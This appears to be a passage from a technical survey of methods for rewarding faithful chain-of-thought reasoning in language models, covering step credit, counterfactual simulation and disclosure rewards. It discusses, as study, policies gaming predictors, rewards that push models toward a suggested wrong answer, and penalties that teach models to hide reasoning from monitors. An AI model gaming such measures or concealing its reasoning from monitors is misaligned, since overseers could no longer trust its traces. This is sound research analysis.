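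credit of step n = |ℓ(answer, original weights) − ℓ(answer, changed weights)|

Here ℓ is again the average log-probability per token. A large change suggests that the computation behind the line also supports the model's answer.

Each step needs its own changed copy, so measuring 1,000 traces of 50 steps would take 50,000 edits. Li, Bai and colleagues made these measurements only once for each model, on 1,000 correct traces. They labelled the 40% of steps with the highest credit as important, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels during reinforcement learning.

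The policy is rewarded for correct answers, with a small penalty for length, but not for depending on its steps. The predicted credit only changes how much of the resulting advantage each step receives. In a correct rollout with a positive advantage, unimportant steps receive half of it for the larger model and 70% for the smaller one. If the length penalty makes a correct rollout's advantage negative, important steps receive none of it. Steps in wrong answers keep the ordinary advantage.

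The aim was to shorten the reasoning without removing useful steps. Across six maths benchmarks, the average response of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 6,557 tokens to 2,491, while accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. A version that chose the important steps by editing the text reached similar accuracy, but its responses were longer.

Unlearning a step might change the answer even if the model never uses that step. For example, an update that makes "81 ÷ 3 = 27" less likely could weaken the model's division in general. To check for this, the researchers tested the changed models on 25 unrelated problems. Accuracy was about the same whether they had unlearned important or unimportant steps. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out damage to a skill that the step and the answer both need.

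The policy could also learn to write steps that merely look important to the predictor. Li, Bai and colleagues didn't test for this directly. The potential gain is limited because the credit never increases an advantage.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

Hase and Potts proposed counterfactual simulation training in 2026. As Basu and Chakraborty describe it, the method rewards a model for reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would do if the question were different.

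In the pen problem, the simulator might read the trace ending in "27 × 2 = 54" and predict the model's answer if each pen cost 3. The model then answers that question. A natural reward would be 1 if the prediction matches the answer and 0 otherwise. The network from the first section doubles the last sub-answer whatever the price, so it would answer 54 when the simulator would predict 81, and its reward would be 0. Editing the sub-answers could not reveal this mismatch.

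This approach tests whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour across questions, but only for the changes that someone includes. It also takes a lot of compute, since according to Basu and Chakraborty it requires a simulator with 235 billion parameters. A simulator that large could solve the pen problem by itself, so it would predict the model's answer correctly whenever the model was right, even if the trace didn't help. Comparing its predictions with and without the trace would show how much the trace contributed.

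Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* that Hase and Potts trained and tested only on questions with two possible answers. A guess would be right half the time on such questions, and explaining a choice between two options is easier than explaining a number.

### Disclosing what influenced an answer

Fu and colleagues reward a model for stating that something in the prompt influenced its answer. They add information to each prompt, such as new evidence, a suggested answer or an incentive to mislead, and define a target answer that this addition should encourage. A frozen 122-billion-parameter model then separately checks whether the final answer matches the target and whether the trace names the addition as a reason for giving the target answer.

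| Answer matches the target | Trace names the addition as a reason | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

This reward encourages disclosure, but also encourages the model to go along with the addition. Suppose the prompt suggests the wrong answer 74 for the pen problem. Two rollouts answer 74 and name the suggestion as their reason, while two ignore it and correctly answer 54. Their rewards are 4, 4, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the last two an advantage of −1. A separate reward for correct answers could counteract this, but the formula doesn't include one.

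To evaluate the models, Fu and colleagues estimate how often a monitor notices the addition when it really caused the answer. Let p₁ be the share of target answers with the addition, p₀ the share without it, and T the share of target answers with the addition that the monitor flags. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, they prove that the detection rate for answers caused by the addition lies between

max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) and min(1, T/R)

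If the model answers 74 in 40% of cases with the suggestion and 20% without it, R is 0.5. A monitor that flags 70% of these answers has a detection rate between 0.4 and 1.

Fu and colleagues multiply each bound by the share of non-target answers that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged to get two scores. Reinforcement learning raised both scores for all three models they trained, with each of three monitors. The lower score rose by 0.07 to 25 points out of 100. Training on edited examples of disclosure also raised both scores in every case, so the improvement doesn't require reinforcement learning.

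The lower score can rise simply because the model gives the suggested answer more often. If the share of answers that are 74 when the suggestion is present rises from 40% to 80%, while p₀ and T stay the same, R becomes 0.75 and the lower bound rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A model can also score well by naming the suggestion whenever its answer matches it, even when it would have given that answer anyway. Both effects follow from the formulas, but the experiments don't establish how much either contributed. Fu and colleagues caution that higher scores do not establish that the reasoning is more faithful.

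They also cite earlier evidence that penalising what a model writes in its trace can teach it to stop writing it.

### What a gain implies about internal computation

A rise in causal importance means that cutting the text now changes the model's answer more than it did before. Several different computations could produce this change in behaviour. For example, the network that doubles its last sub-answer can score highly on causal importance and on tests that drop or edit a step.

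Some of the other rewards provide even less direct evidence about the policy. Sufficiency depends on what another model can recover from the text, CRoS on how the starting model responds to it, and the disclosure reward on how a judge reads it. All three could improve without any change in how the policy reaches its answer. Interventional step credit comes closest to testing internal computation because it changes the weights. But Li, Bai and colleagues measured it before reinforcement learning and used a predictor afterwards, so their results don't establish how the trained policy uses its steps.

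Training a model to raise a measure also makes that measure weaker evidence, so results on a different measure are more informative. Rewarding causal importance improved sufficiency, which suggests that the traces had become clearer on those tasks. In the Gemma experiments, however, the same kind of reward lowered the share of hints the model acknowledged from 18.8% to 10.7%. Greater dependence on the text therefore doesn't guarantee that the text includes everything that influenced the answer.

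To support a claim about the network's internals, researchers would need to examine the trained network. In the pen problem, they could use a probe to check whether the network already represents 54 before it writes 96, and interchange interventions to check whether it uses "pens each" as the text describes.
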